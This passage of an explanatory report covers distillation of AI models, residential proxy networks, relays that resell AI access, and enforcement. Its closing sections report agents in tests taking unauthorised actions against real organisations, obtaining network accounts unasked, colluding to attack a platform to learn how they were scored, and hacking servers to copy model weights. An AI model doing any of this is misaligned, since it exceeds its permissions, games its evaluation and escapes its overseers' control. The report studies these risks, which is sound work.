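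*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem with how researchers test defences. They usually train a student model on the protected output and measure it straight away. A real competitor would then train the student with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good results. Some defences that had looked effective failed after this extra step. Simple attacks, using data that anyone can easily get from current APIs, improved reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden text. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct roughly how the model reasoned.

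If they are right, the number of reasoning tokens is a poor measure of how much a competitor learns. But O’Shei reports some contrary evidence from OpenAI, whose student models did better with exact reasoning than with summaries on programming and defensive security tasks, even after light reinforcement learning. Both results could hold if more reinforcement learning closes the gap, or if exact reasoning matters more for some skills than for others.

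The defences have cost Anthropic money too. 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Distillers are paying customers when their payment cards are valid, so a provider under financial pressure has a reason not to look too hard for them.

### OpenAI's defences and the US advisory

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attack that began in the first week of July 2026 and targeted the company's own models. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model would reproduce its protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

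OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, describes model training, safeguards on individual requests, and investigation of whole campaigns. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now discards hidden reasoning when someone edits the messages that came before it. It also scans the instructions that a model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

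That is a very large improvement, but an attacker can automate the attempts. At a 0.2% success rate, about 24 of 12,000 attempts would succeed, and the lab that tested 12,000 techniques on Claude needed only a few good ones. A low success rate therefore has to be combined with limits on how often an account can fail. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a news item written by software and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

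The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends three things to US AI companies.

First, monitoring can look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. The agencies suggest comparing each account's usage with the subscription it pays for, and watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance or for traffic on the scale of a large business. These signals work with any address. However, a programmer who buys a month's subscription to finish one big project can produce the same signals, so they are better grounds for a closer look than for a ban.

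The second is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. Distillers may not notice slightly worse answers, whereas they would know to switch accounts if they got an error message. But an honest customer suspected by mistake may not notice either, and could put faulty code into use with no ban to appeal against. The same agencies report that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the data they collect, partly to detect such measures, so these companies are more likely than honest customers to notice the altered answers.

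In the third, AI companies, cloud platforms and services that combine several models compare what they see. This would help because distillers spread their requests over several companies and switch automatically when one blocks them. The companies can share a fixed prompt or a server's address without exposing much about ordinary users, but sharing names, payment cards or conversations would expose much more and could spread one company's mistaken ban to all the others.

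### When one request is enough

Distillers need a great many answers, but someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few. Most of the defences above don't address that case. Summarising the reasoning doesn't help if the answer itself is dangerous, and one conversation won't exceed a volume limit.

A customer of the relay that Anthropic traced to the account farm used Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Claude drafted all of it in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The proposal was to find genes that the virus uses to shut down part of the immune system, and to confirm that deleting one makes the virus less harmful in mice. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

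Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also let through most of the toxin research that Anthropic describes, because Anthropic built them to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds that might become painkillers. No classifier can determine a scientist's intentions from a technical question. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

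When dangerous requests are very rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose one request in ten million is dangerous. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would stop about 10,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it caught. That may be acceptable if the only consequence is a refusal, but not if each flag leads to a ban or a call to the police.

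Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through trusted user programmes, which check who people are and where they work before giving them access. The provider withholds a few capabilities until a customer has shown a legitimate need, rather than watching everyone for signs of misuse. A household address then doesn't help someone gain access, and anyone running a relay would have to get hold of an approved scientist's account.

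Account linking still helps somewhat, because closing a relay cuts off the dangerous customer along with the harmless ones. Monitoring also requires the provider to keep some records, but some businesses have agreements under which it doesn't store their prompts. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers avoided its controls.

None of this works on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. There is no account to close, and the developer never sees the prompts. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a model distilled from Claude's answers, and that such a model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even if the answers contained little about either. If the developer then publishes the model's weights, no provider can monitor or block the use of those skills. Defences against distillation can't catch a person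 who asks a single dangerous question, but they may delay the release of an unmonitored model that could answer it.

### Finding a person for the police

When police ask an AI provider who sent a message, the provider can give them an IP address and the account details. If the sender used a residential proxy, the address leads only to the exit node's household, and the police would need the proxy company's records to trace the message further. If the sender paid with their own card, the account details are a quicker way to identify them.

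With a relay, the account details lead to the operator, or to someone whose card or identity the operator used. Only the operator can connect a prompt to a customer, and may have asked that customer only for a cryptocurrency payment. A stolen API key is even worse for investigators, because it leads to the victim of the theft. Anthropic describes criminals from a data-theft group who used one company's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

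Prompts can sometimes help identify a user when the address doesn't. People paste in their own code, server addresses and project plans, and Anthropic connected three nicknames to one French-speaking member of that group. Police may be able to match a nickname to a forum account, a payment or an arrest elsewhere, though a nickname alone isn't a legal identity. This method works less well on careful people because it depends on users making mistakes.

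### Passports and rented identities

An identity check can give the provider a user's name at the start. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. AI News also recommends stronger checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which often get discounts or free credit that relays resell.

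An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie for Anthropic. Anthropic can look at the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy or store the images. Contracts limit Persona to verification and fraud prevention. TechRadar reported in April that some users still worried about how the companies might use their data. Their concern is reasonable, since people can't replace a leaked face as they can a password. A verified account also ties a person's name to everything they ask, which may deter people with questions about their health or government.

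Some honest people can't pass an identity check. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, which rules out people who are waiting for a replacement passport or have only provisional papers. If a provider wrongly flagged 10,000 users and 5% of them had no accepted document, 500 people would lose their accounts. Immigrants, travellers and people who share a mobile IP address would be affected more often, because they are more likely to look as if they are somewhere they shouldn't be.

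Dishonest people can rent an identity through agents like those Qian describes. If a verified identity cost $30, roughly the top price for a Worldcoin scan, 3,500 of them would cost $105,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but a student could not.

Identity checks work better when the provider also bans accounts quickly. If the provider accepts each document only once, the operator needs another person's document to replace each banned account. An operator who lost 42,000 accounts a day would have to spend about $1.3 million a day on new identities at that price, and would soon run out of people to recruit. If bans are slow, the operator pays once and keeps the account for months. The check covers only the account holder, however, so a relay's customers never have to show a passport.

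### Proving eligibility without giving a name

Privacy-preserving credentials are meant to keep most of the benefit of an identity check without telling the provider who the customer is. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed one kind, which they call "personhood credentials", in 2024. In outline, it would work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a person's documents once and puts a digital credential on their phone. Each person can get only one from that issuer.
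2. When the person signs up with an AI provider, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential. The proof doesn't contain the person's name or document number.
3. The provider receives a pseudonym that is always the same for that person on its service but different on every other service. The provider and the issuer can't use it to work out who the person is or what else they have joined.

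If the provider bans the pseudonym, the person can't simply open another account from a different household's IP address. A similar credential could prove that someone lives in a supported country without giving their address. The provider would have no passport photos to lose in a data breach, and people could ask sensitive questions without attaching their names.

Such credentials would be good at making bans last and would make it harder for one person to run thousands of accounts. They wouldn't help the police identify a suspect, because they are designed to hide the holder's name. They would also be of little use for companies' API accounts, since one account may legitimately serve thousands of people.

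The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, argued in 2025 that mathematical proofs of this kind aren't enough to protect privacy. Websites can still demand proofs they don't need and record visitors' IP addresses and device details. People without documents would remain shut out, perhaps from many more services if the checks became so convenient that every website adopted them. A government that issues the credentials could also keep a critic off much of the internet by refusing or revoking one.

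Rented identities would also remain a problem. Someone who would sell an iris scan for less than $30 might also rent out a credential, and the provider would know even less about who was using it. Limiting each person to one credential would make rentals scarcer, and a banned seller would lose their own access, but that loss would matter little to someone who had never planned to use the service.

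## Have seizures, lawsuits and new rules reduced the supply?

Between January and November 2026, Google and police in several countries acted against four residential proxy suppliers. Each operation cut a supplier off from devices, but household IP addresses are still cheap and easy to buy. The survey Rijo cites recorded low prices in August, a month after the FBI seized NetNut's domains.

| Target | Who acted | Legal basis | What they seized or disabled |
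|---|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA, January | Google, with Cloudflare, Spur and Lumen | A US court order that Google obtained | Dozens of domains, and Android apps containing IPIDEA's SDKs |
| SocksEscort, March | US Justice Department, with police abroad | Criminal seizure warrants | 34 domains, 23 servers and about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency |
| NetNut, July | FBI and US tax investigators, with Google, Lumen and others | FBI seizure, and Google's terms of service | Hundreds of domains, and NetNut's Google accounts |
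| XCPE, October | Google and security companies, with Japan's National Police Agency | Legal action by Google | Domains and servers that controlled the devices |

### From proxy companies to a TV box maker

Google brought a civil case against IPIDEA, so it needed a judge's order but no criminal charge. Decipher reports that Google took down the domains that controlled the devices and those that marketed IPIDEA's services. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* names Cloudflare, Spur and Lumen as partners. According to Paganini's *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks* (2026), Google's Android security software now removes apps with IPIDEA's SDKs and blocks new installations.

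SocksEscort was a smaller service that ran on thousands of infected routers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware and Defrauded Thousands* describes seizure warrants against a few dozen domains registered in the United States. The servers were in seven countries, so the operation also needed police outside the United States. Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud* reports that officials disconnected the infected routers from the service and planned to notify the countries where the routers were located.

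NetNut was a harder target because its parent company, Alarum, trades on Nasdaq and says it cares about consent. The FBI seized NetNut domains on 2 July. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control devices, which Google's terms of service allowed it to do without going to court. Alarum's lawyer told Krebs on Security (2026) that the company would cooperate fully with investigators. NetNut's .io website stayed up for a time after the FBI seized its .com address, but the network's servers appeared to be down.

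The XCPE operation took place in late October, and Google announced it on 2 November. It targeted a manufacturer instead of a proxy company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a maker of Android devices, built a backdoor into its own products and sold criminals access to it. More than 1.3 million TV boxes had the backdoor. Buyers used it to commit advertising fraud, install more malware and turn the boxes into exit nodes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the same malware was also on karaoke machines, digital signs and devices for remote medical care.

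Devices find their control servers by domain name, so seizing the domain stops them from receiving the operator's instructions but leaves the software installed. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) explains that if an owner uninstalls XCPE, it reinstalls itself from a separate part of the box's storage at the next restart. Popa reached some other boxes as a plug-in for botnets such as Vo1d, and whoever controls such a botnet could install a competitor's plug-in instead.

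### How far did supply fall?

Google said that the operations against IPIDEA and NetNut each cut the pool of available devices by millions, but it gave no before-and-after counts. A loss of millions would be a large part of NetNut's network, which Google had estimated at two million devices or more.

The largest figure comes from XCPE. Google expects to have cut off at least 10 million devices beyond the 1.3 million boxes, because it also took down the domains of Videostrong's criminal customers, who spread their software by other routes too. This is a forecast, and some of those customers were in advertising fraud, so it doesn't mean that 10 million exit nodes disappeared. Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, thinks the number of affected devices is probably much higher than 1.3 million, and says the operation is probably the largest yet against TV boxes with backdoors.

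By 8 July, Alarum's shares had fallen roughly 67% in a week, to $2.62, which implies a price of about $7.90 before the seizure. The fall shows how badly investors thought the seizure would hurt Alarum. It is weak evidence of a smaller supply of home connections, because the company could lose its customers and face legal costs even if every device soon joined another network.

Some customers moved from IPIDEA to NetNut after Google acted against IPIDEA in January. Brundage told Krebs on Security that NetNut became much more popular after that, and that the two were similar in size, quality, daily traffic and price. The FBI seized NetNut in July, and nobody has published figures on where its customers went next.

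Infoblox's data also suggest that the industry survived the first operation, against IPIDEA. Three months later, in April 2026, lookups of proxy services' domains were still well above their January 2025 level. They may have dipped in the meantime, but not for long enough to undo the growth.

The evidence from autumn 2026 is indirect, but it doesn't suggest a shortage. In October, Oxylabs relaunched as Source after a private equity firm invested $130 million at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion. Investors seem to have seen NetNut's seizure as Alarum's problem rather than the industry's. On 4 November, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that several White House staff members had proxy services on their computers or phones, which let strangers rent the internet addresses those devices were using.

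A real shortage might deter companies that scrape in bulk, but hardly anyone who uses a household address to log in to an AI account. If prices rose tenfold, from $4.90 to $49 per gigabyte, copying the text of the online shop's million pages would cost $4,900 instead of $490. A million characters of conversation with an AI model would cost about five cents instead of half a cent.

### Why one company at a time isn't enough

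After the NetNut seizure, Google Threat Intelligence Group explained that damaged networks can look healthy because a proxy company that loses its own devices starts buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. IPIDEA had done this in the months after January.

Suppose five companies have two million devices each, and police cut one company off from all of its devices. It rents access from the other four and keeps its brand, website and customers. The total supply has fallen by 20%, from ten million devices to eight million. If customers still want the same amount of data, each remaining device has to carry 25% more. At the 50 megabytes a day that Bright Data reports as its average, that is an extra 12.5 megabytes a day, which most households wouldn't notice.

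So total capacity can stay the same even when the operation against one company succeeds. The number of different addresses falls, though, which matters most to customers who need many of them.

A company that mainly resells would lose even less. If the operator in Lumen's example lost all its own devices, it would lose only a tenth of what it sells.

Google concluded in July that it would have to target several connected providers at once. XCPE was a step in that direction, because one backdoor supplied several proxy services. According to Krebs on Security, the infected boxes routinely downloaded SDKs from NetNut, EarnFM, Traffmonetizer and Honeygain, among others. Closing the backdoor reduces what all of them can resell to one another. This approach would work less well against SDKs in thousands of separate apps, which have no single supplier.

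Fixing a weakness can also help without removing any exit nodes. After Synthient showed how Kimwolf's operators reached other devices in people's homes, dozens of proxy companies changed their networks to block that access, which let them stay in business while limiting the damage their customers could do. Kimwolf broke into smaller pieces whose attacks were easier to manage. In March, US, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the control systems of Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had taken over more than three million devices.

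### App stores, shops and internet companies

Platforms can act faster than courts because they write their own rules. Google has banned Videostrong, and any company Videostrong later sets up, from making certified Android devices or supplying software to other certified manufacturers. Google normally tests a device's software before certifying it, but Videostrong passed because its malicious code loaded only after the buyer first switched the box on. Google says it has since changed its review.

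The ban doesn't stop anyone from making uncertified boxes, which Google doesn't control. Shops have more influence over these boxes. In November 2025 Krebs on Security found that large US retailers, including Best Buy and Walmart, were selling a box called Superbox for around $400, although security experts warned that it needed software that relays strangers' traffic. IST suggests that policymakers ask what help retailers and app stores need to recognise such products.

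LG has promised to suspend TV apps that keep their proxy option. This could considerably reduce the consent-based supply, given how many apps in LG's store contained proxy code. But suspending an app may not remove it from TVs that already have it. Proxy companies could also move to TV brands with looser rules, probably quite easily given Bright Data's long list of partners.

Internet providers can reach every device in a home, including the no-name boxes. Google has asked them to block the servers that control malicious networks. They could also look for exit nodes themselves, using software like Ali and colleagues', if they were willing to analyse all their customers' traffic. IST reports that providers already share information and work with police, but can't solve the problem alone.

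An internet provider can more easily justify blocking a botnet than blocking a customer who chose to install Honeygain. The customer may be breaking a contract that forbids reselling bandwidth, but a warning would be a more proportionate first step.

### When is it illegal to sell a residential proxy?

In the United States, selling access to home connections is generally legal if the owners have agreed to it. A company can break the law by obtaining the devices without consent or by knowingly helping customers commit crimes. The main precedent is 911 S5, a service built on infected Windows computers that sold access to more than 19 million IP addresses. US prosecutors charged its alleged operator, YunHe Wang, with computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering conspiracies in 2024, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on him and his companies.

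The law is least clear about apps that mention bandwidth sharing in a long list of terms. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it would have to show that the wording misled people, which takes longer than seizing a botnet's domains. No general US law requires proxy sellers to identify their customers. IST wrote in February 2026 that residential proxies weren't a focus for US policymakers, and that many people in Washington hadn't heard of them.

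EU law is stricter about consent. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a company usually needs the user's consent to store software or data on a device, or to read data from it, unless a service the user asked for needs it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that consent to be informed and specific. The Petflix prompt might well fail that test, because it mentioned only occasional use despite the very high limit. Since August 2025, makers of internet-connected wireless products have had to ensure that their products don't misuse network resources, which gives regulators a reason to take boxes with proxy malware off the market.

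Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, could have the opposite effect because it requires Apple and Google to allow app stores other than their own. Apple and Google can still take proportionate security measures, but a developer whose app is removed from Google's store for including a proxy SDK may find another store that accepts it.

IPIDEA and Videostrong are both Chinese companies. Chinese criminal law forbids taking control of other people's computers, and companies need official approval to run connections across the border, so a service that infected televisions or helped people in China get around its internet controls would be breaking Chinese law too. But Chinese police have less reason to pursue a company whose exit nodes and customers are mostly abroad, and the 2026 operations relied on US courts, US domain registrations and Google's own systems.

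### When is it illegal to resell access to an AI model?

A relay's legal position also depends on how it gets the access it sells. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* distinguishes activities that may be crimes, such as stealing credit cards or getting around China's internet controls without permission, from those that may only violate a provider's terms.

Breaking those terms is normally a civil matter. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court narrowed the main computer crime law, holding that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't violate the law just by using the system for a forbidden purpose. An operator who pays for a Claude subscription under a real name and shares it with ten customers is therefore hard to prosecute under that law. An operator who uses stolen API keys or false identities is much more exposed to prosecution, including for wire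 fraud.

The US also has no general ban on letting people in China use an American model. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in 2026 requiring an export licence for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions its legal basis. The department relied on a rule that treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Someone who sends Claude a prompt gets an answer, not a copy of the model, and the department has said that potential access alone isn't a release. It might have done better to add the models to its list of controlled items.

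In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to the use of controlled technology over the internet. The bill mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud. It would cover relays only if the government also put the AI models on the control list.

The EU has no law specifically about relays, but ordinary law covers some of what they do. Selling logs of customers' conversations without a legal basis would violate the GDPR, and advertising one model while supplying another misleads consumers.

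Since 2023, China has required providers of public AI services to control content and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment. The major US models aren't officially available on the mainland, so a relay that sells them openly to the public is unlikely to comply with these rules. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports a Chinese crackdown on Western models, but also describes relays that still operate openly.

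### Does Washington already have the tools?

In November 2026, Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argued in the online journal Lawfare that resellers in a "token black market" illegally sell China access to American models. They said the resellers are easy to find because they advertise openly and take ordinary payments.

An article in Just Security proposes escalating in phases against the companies behind distillation. The government could put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and impose financial sanctions under emergency powers. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft".

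Sanctions suit a few large targets, such as Alibaba and the other companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. These companies buy foreign chips, raise money abroad and have customers outside China, so sanctions could cost them more than they gain from distillation. Prosecutors could also use fraud law against suppliers of stolen keys and false identities. That would leave ordinary distillation alone, which matters because companies such as OpenAI offer tools for it, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026).

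The United States can also act against some of the relays' infrastructure. US hosting companies rented out the cluster of 304 relays that Team Cymru watched, so a court could order those companies to shut it down. Microsoft had already won an order to seize a website in its case over OpenAI's image generator. Many relays also accept stablecoins, which their issuers can usually freeze.

The retail trade is too scattered for enforcement to work well. Shutting down the 80,000 relay servers Team Cymru identified at 100 a week would take more than 15 years, even if nobody set up a new one. US authorities also have little control over payments in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Qian finds that every control AI companies have added, from phone verification to live identity checks, has led to a service for getting around it.

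Sanctions on AI labs wouldn't remove the demand either. Ordinary users help pay for the relays, according to an article in Lawfare, and most of them would still want cheap access if Alibaba stopped distilling Claude. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Uren, who writes a security newsletter, doubted that the government's plans would worry the labs much.

Another article in Lawfare argues that tighter export controls could make things worse. Chinese companies that can't buy what they need rely more on their government for resources, which gives them more reason to pursue its priorities, including acquiring foreign AI capabilities. This argument is plausible for chips but less convincing for stolen API keys, since Chinese labs wouldn't become much more dependent on Beijing if US prosecutors arrested the thieves.

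Dagher, Xiao and Feldman are therefore right that the government could do more now, especially about fraud, US servers and the largest buyers. But calling the whole trade illegal goes too far, because some of it only breaks contracts. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party blames gaps in both policy and enforcement for China's continued access to American technology, so it doesn't think better use of existing law would be enough.

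The Atlantic Council, another think tank, proposes regulating the whole chain. AI companies would have to know who owns every reseller and business customer, and the government would track people who start new companies after it acts against their old ones. This would help with a relay like the one MiniMax allegedly ran behind a shell company, but not with one that opens personal accounts under rented names and never tells the provider it is a reseller.

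### Should proxy companies have to check their customers?

The larger proxy companies already claim to vet their customers. Bright Data, for example, limits what new customers can do on its household network until they pass a review of their identity and intended use.

Honeygain strictly checks who buys its bandwidth but may be less careful about who supplies it. Its software was among the SDKs that XCPE installed on people's TV boxes. Honeygain may not have known, since a box maker could sign up as an ordinary app developer.

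Resellers are the bigger gap in customer screening, because they may skip the checks that the network's owner makes. A legal duty to identify customers would have little effect if it applied only to the owner. The law would also need to make each reseller identify its own customers and make the owner cut off resellers that don't.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar measure, which would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department's explanation of the proposal listed proxy services among the products it would cover.

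The main benefit would be in tracing crimes after they happen. A gateway's records may now lead only to another reseller or an anonymous cryptocurrency payment. If the duty applied at every step, police could trace an attack on a bank from the household's IP address to a named buyer. Criminals could still rent identities, and some sellers would move to countries without such a law. Those sellers would lose access to US domains and payment companies, making them harder to find and pay.

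A duty to prove that device owners had consented might reduce the supply more. Networks that rely on botnets would lose much of what they sell, and the rest would have to pay more households or app developers. If Brundage is right that botnets have pushed prices down, lawful customers have been benefiting from stolen bandwidth and would have to pay more. The extra cost would be small for a company that checks its advertisements in 20 countries, but it could be considerable for one that compares millions of prices a day.

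Identity checks would create problems for some lawful users besides the expense. A journalist who uses household addresses to investigate a government's websites might not want a proxy company to keep a copy of their passport, especially since the company also records which sites they visit. Proxy companies could also turn away researchers, as Honeygain did with Huang and colleagues. A law could make an exception for academic work, but the proxy companies would probably decide who qualified, and they have an interest in refusing people who want to study them.

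## Could an autonomous AI agent obtain and use such a network?

AI agents already send traffic through residential proxies when the people running them pay for the service. No AI agent is publicly known to have bought a residential proxy on its own initiative or built a proxy network by taking over home devices.

| Route | What it takes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The operator supplies the proxy | The operator's account and money, and sometimes a customer check | Several companies sell products for this |
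| The agent buys one on its own initiative | Money it can spend, and a seller that accepts an agent as a customer | At least one seller advertises to agents directly, but there is no known purchase |
| The agent takes over devices | Hacking skill, and servers to run the network | Agents have broken into test servers, but there is no known proxy network |

### Proxies made for agents

In August 2025 Bright Data launched a connector that lets AI agents search the web and fetch pages through its systems. Anyone could make 5,000 requests a month for free. According to insideHPC's *Bright Data Launches The Web MCP for AI Agents Live Web Access* (2025), 15,000 developers had tried it in a three-month test, and it already handled over 100 million agent interactions a day. The 100 million figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how much of the traffic went through home internet connections.

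Oxylabs sells Agent Browser, a web browser that runs on the company's servers while an agent controls it. It uses Oxylabs' residential proxies and works with Claude's desktop app, among others. Shifter's *Residential Proxies for AI Agents*, a sales page, warns that without household addresses an agent's traffic "gets flagged on every major site". That is probably an exaggeration, but many agents run in data centres, whose addresses websites often block. Signed requests, which let an honest agent identify itself from any address, would remove some of the need for household addresses.

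AI companies treat these products as ordinary. *Bright Data*, a page in Anthropic's plugin directory, offers users of the company's programming tool Claude Code a plugin that gets past websites' bot detection. Anthropic has also complained that Alibaba's operators used residential proxies to get access to Claude. The plugin instead gives Claude access to other people's websites, though the owners of those websites may not see much difference between the two uses.

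The person or company operating the agent normally opens the account for such a product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists Bright Data's connector in its marketplace and tells buyers that they need a Bright Data account. The proxy company can therefore check the operator, and its records link the account to that operator. But it doesn't check each task, so an agent that went beyond its instructions would be using the login of an operator who had already passed the check.

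Spies have also had AI acquire internet infrastructure for them. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operation that it labels GTG-20006 and considers consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group. The operation used AI at nearly every stage:

- AI workflows researched and registered web domains, then set up the hosting for phishing emails.
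- Other workflows sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them.
- When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until the product no longer did.

People intervened mainly to refine the instructions for these workflows. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

The agents acquired the infrastructure for the people running them, and Anthropic describes it as domains and servers, not household connections. The case is good evidence that AI can obtain infrastructure once somebody provides the purpose and, presumably, the money. Signing up for a residential proxy is no harder than registering a domain and configuring a mail server.

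### An agent that pays for itself

To get a proxy its operator hadn't provided, an agent would need money and a seller that didn't insist on identifying a person. At least one such seller seems to exist. ClawHub's *ProxyBase*, a page on a site that distributes add-ons for AI agents, describes a service that sells access to US household IP addresses for about $10 per gigabyte and lets agents register themselves and pay in cryptocurrency.

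The slogan on Product Hunt's *ProxyBase* page includes "no humans required", but one of the purchase procedures on ClawHub pauses while a person sends the money. The service had four followers on Product Hunt, so it may have hardly any customers. Someone is willing to sell to agents, but this doesn't show that an agent has ever bought from the service without instructions.

New payment standards could make the account unnecessary too. Cloudflare's documentation describes two, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol. A server responds to the agent's request with a price, the agent's software pays, and the server delivers what was requested. Neither standard requires the buyer to have an account or a key beforehand. Both have lawful uses, such as letting an agent pay a few cents for an article, but a proxy company could also adopt them.

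The agent would still need funds. Its operator might have given it a wallet for some other purpose, or it might earn or steal the money.

The closest thing to a real case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six companies that provide network services and passed four tests meant to keep bots out.

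So an agent has obtained network services that nobody asked it to obtain. But opening an account is only part of buying a proxy, and it's unclear whether the same agent could have paid or passed an identity check.

AISI reported that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 used Tor, but its account doesn't mention residential proxies. A reader who had gone through AISI's technical report listed a "proxy service" alongside Tor, without giving its type, in a comment under the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The service could have been residential, but nothing published shows that it was.

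The other large incident that month involved OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated with each other during a test, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. METR's main findings don't mention residential proxies.

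### Breaking into devices

An agent without money could try to turn other people's devices into exit nodes. Human criminals do this routinely, and Kimwolf's operators reached devices inside homes through the proxy networks themselves. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, used Claude to speed up similar work, finding and breaking into exposed systems. In one of their thefts, AI agents did nearly all the work, but people were behind the campaign.

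*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a server without human help and install an AI model there. The agent received one prompt naming the target, which ran a website with a security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, gain control of the server, copy over the model and its supporting software, and get the copy to answer questions.

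| Model | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced one in 33% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 runs.

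For a proxy network, the middle column matters more than the last one, because an exit node needs only a small program that forwards traffic, not a copy of a large model. A cheap TV box can run such a program. Even Claude Opus 4, a model from mid-2025, took control of the server every time in this test, which used easy targets, although it rarely completed the remaining steps.

The targets were very easy, though. Each had a single simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored its login details where a successful attacker could find them. The agent also knew which server to attack. Most home devices sit behind a router that blocks incoming connections, so an agent would first have to find exposed ones or another way in. It would then have to keep its software running on thousands of different devices and operate a gateway to reach them. Air and colleagues didn't test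 any of this, or any models newer than those from spring 2026.

### Tests of finding resources and self-copying

A hidden network location is much more useful to an agent that can support itself outside its operator's control than to one its operator can switch off. RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI in 2025, divided this ability into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's systems, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there.

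Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. This measure is generous, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. RepliBench also scored the parts separately, but an agent with a 50% chance at each of four stages would get through all four in a row only 6% of the time.

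Later work combined some of these parts. In one experiment, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and copied itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

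The researchers had rented all four machines, equipped them with suitable chips and put a flaw in each target. The agent therefore didn't have to find or pay for computing power, the part of the problem closest to buying a proxy. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and couldn't copy their own weights, so they copied Qwen's, which was easier than true self-copying.

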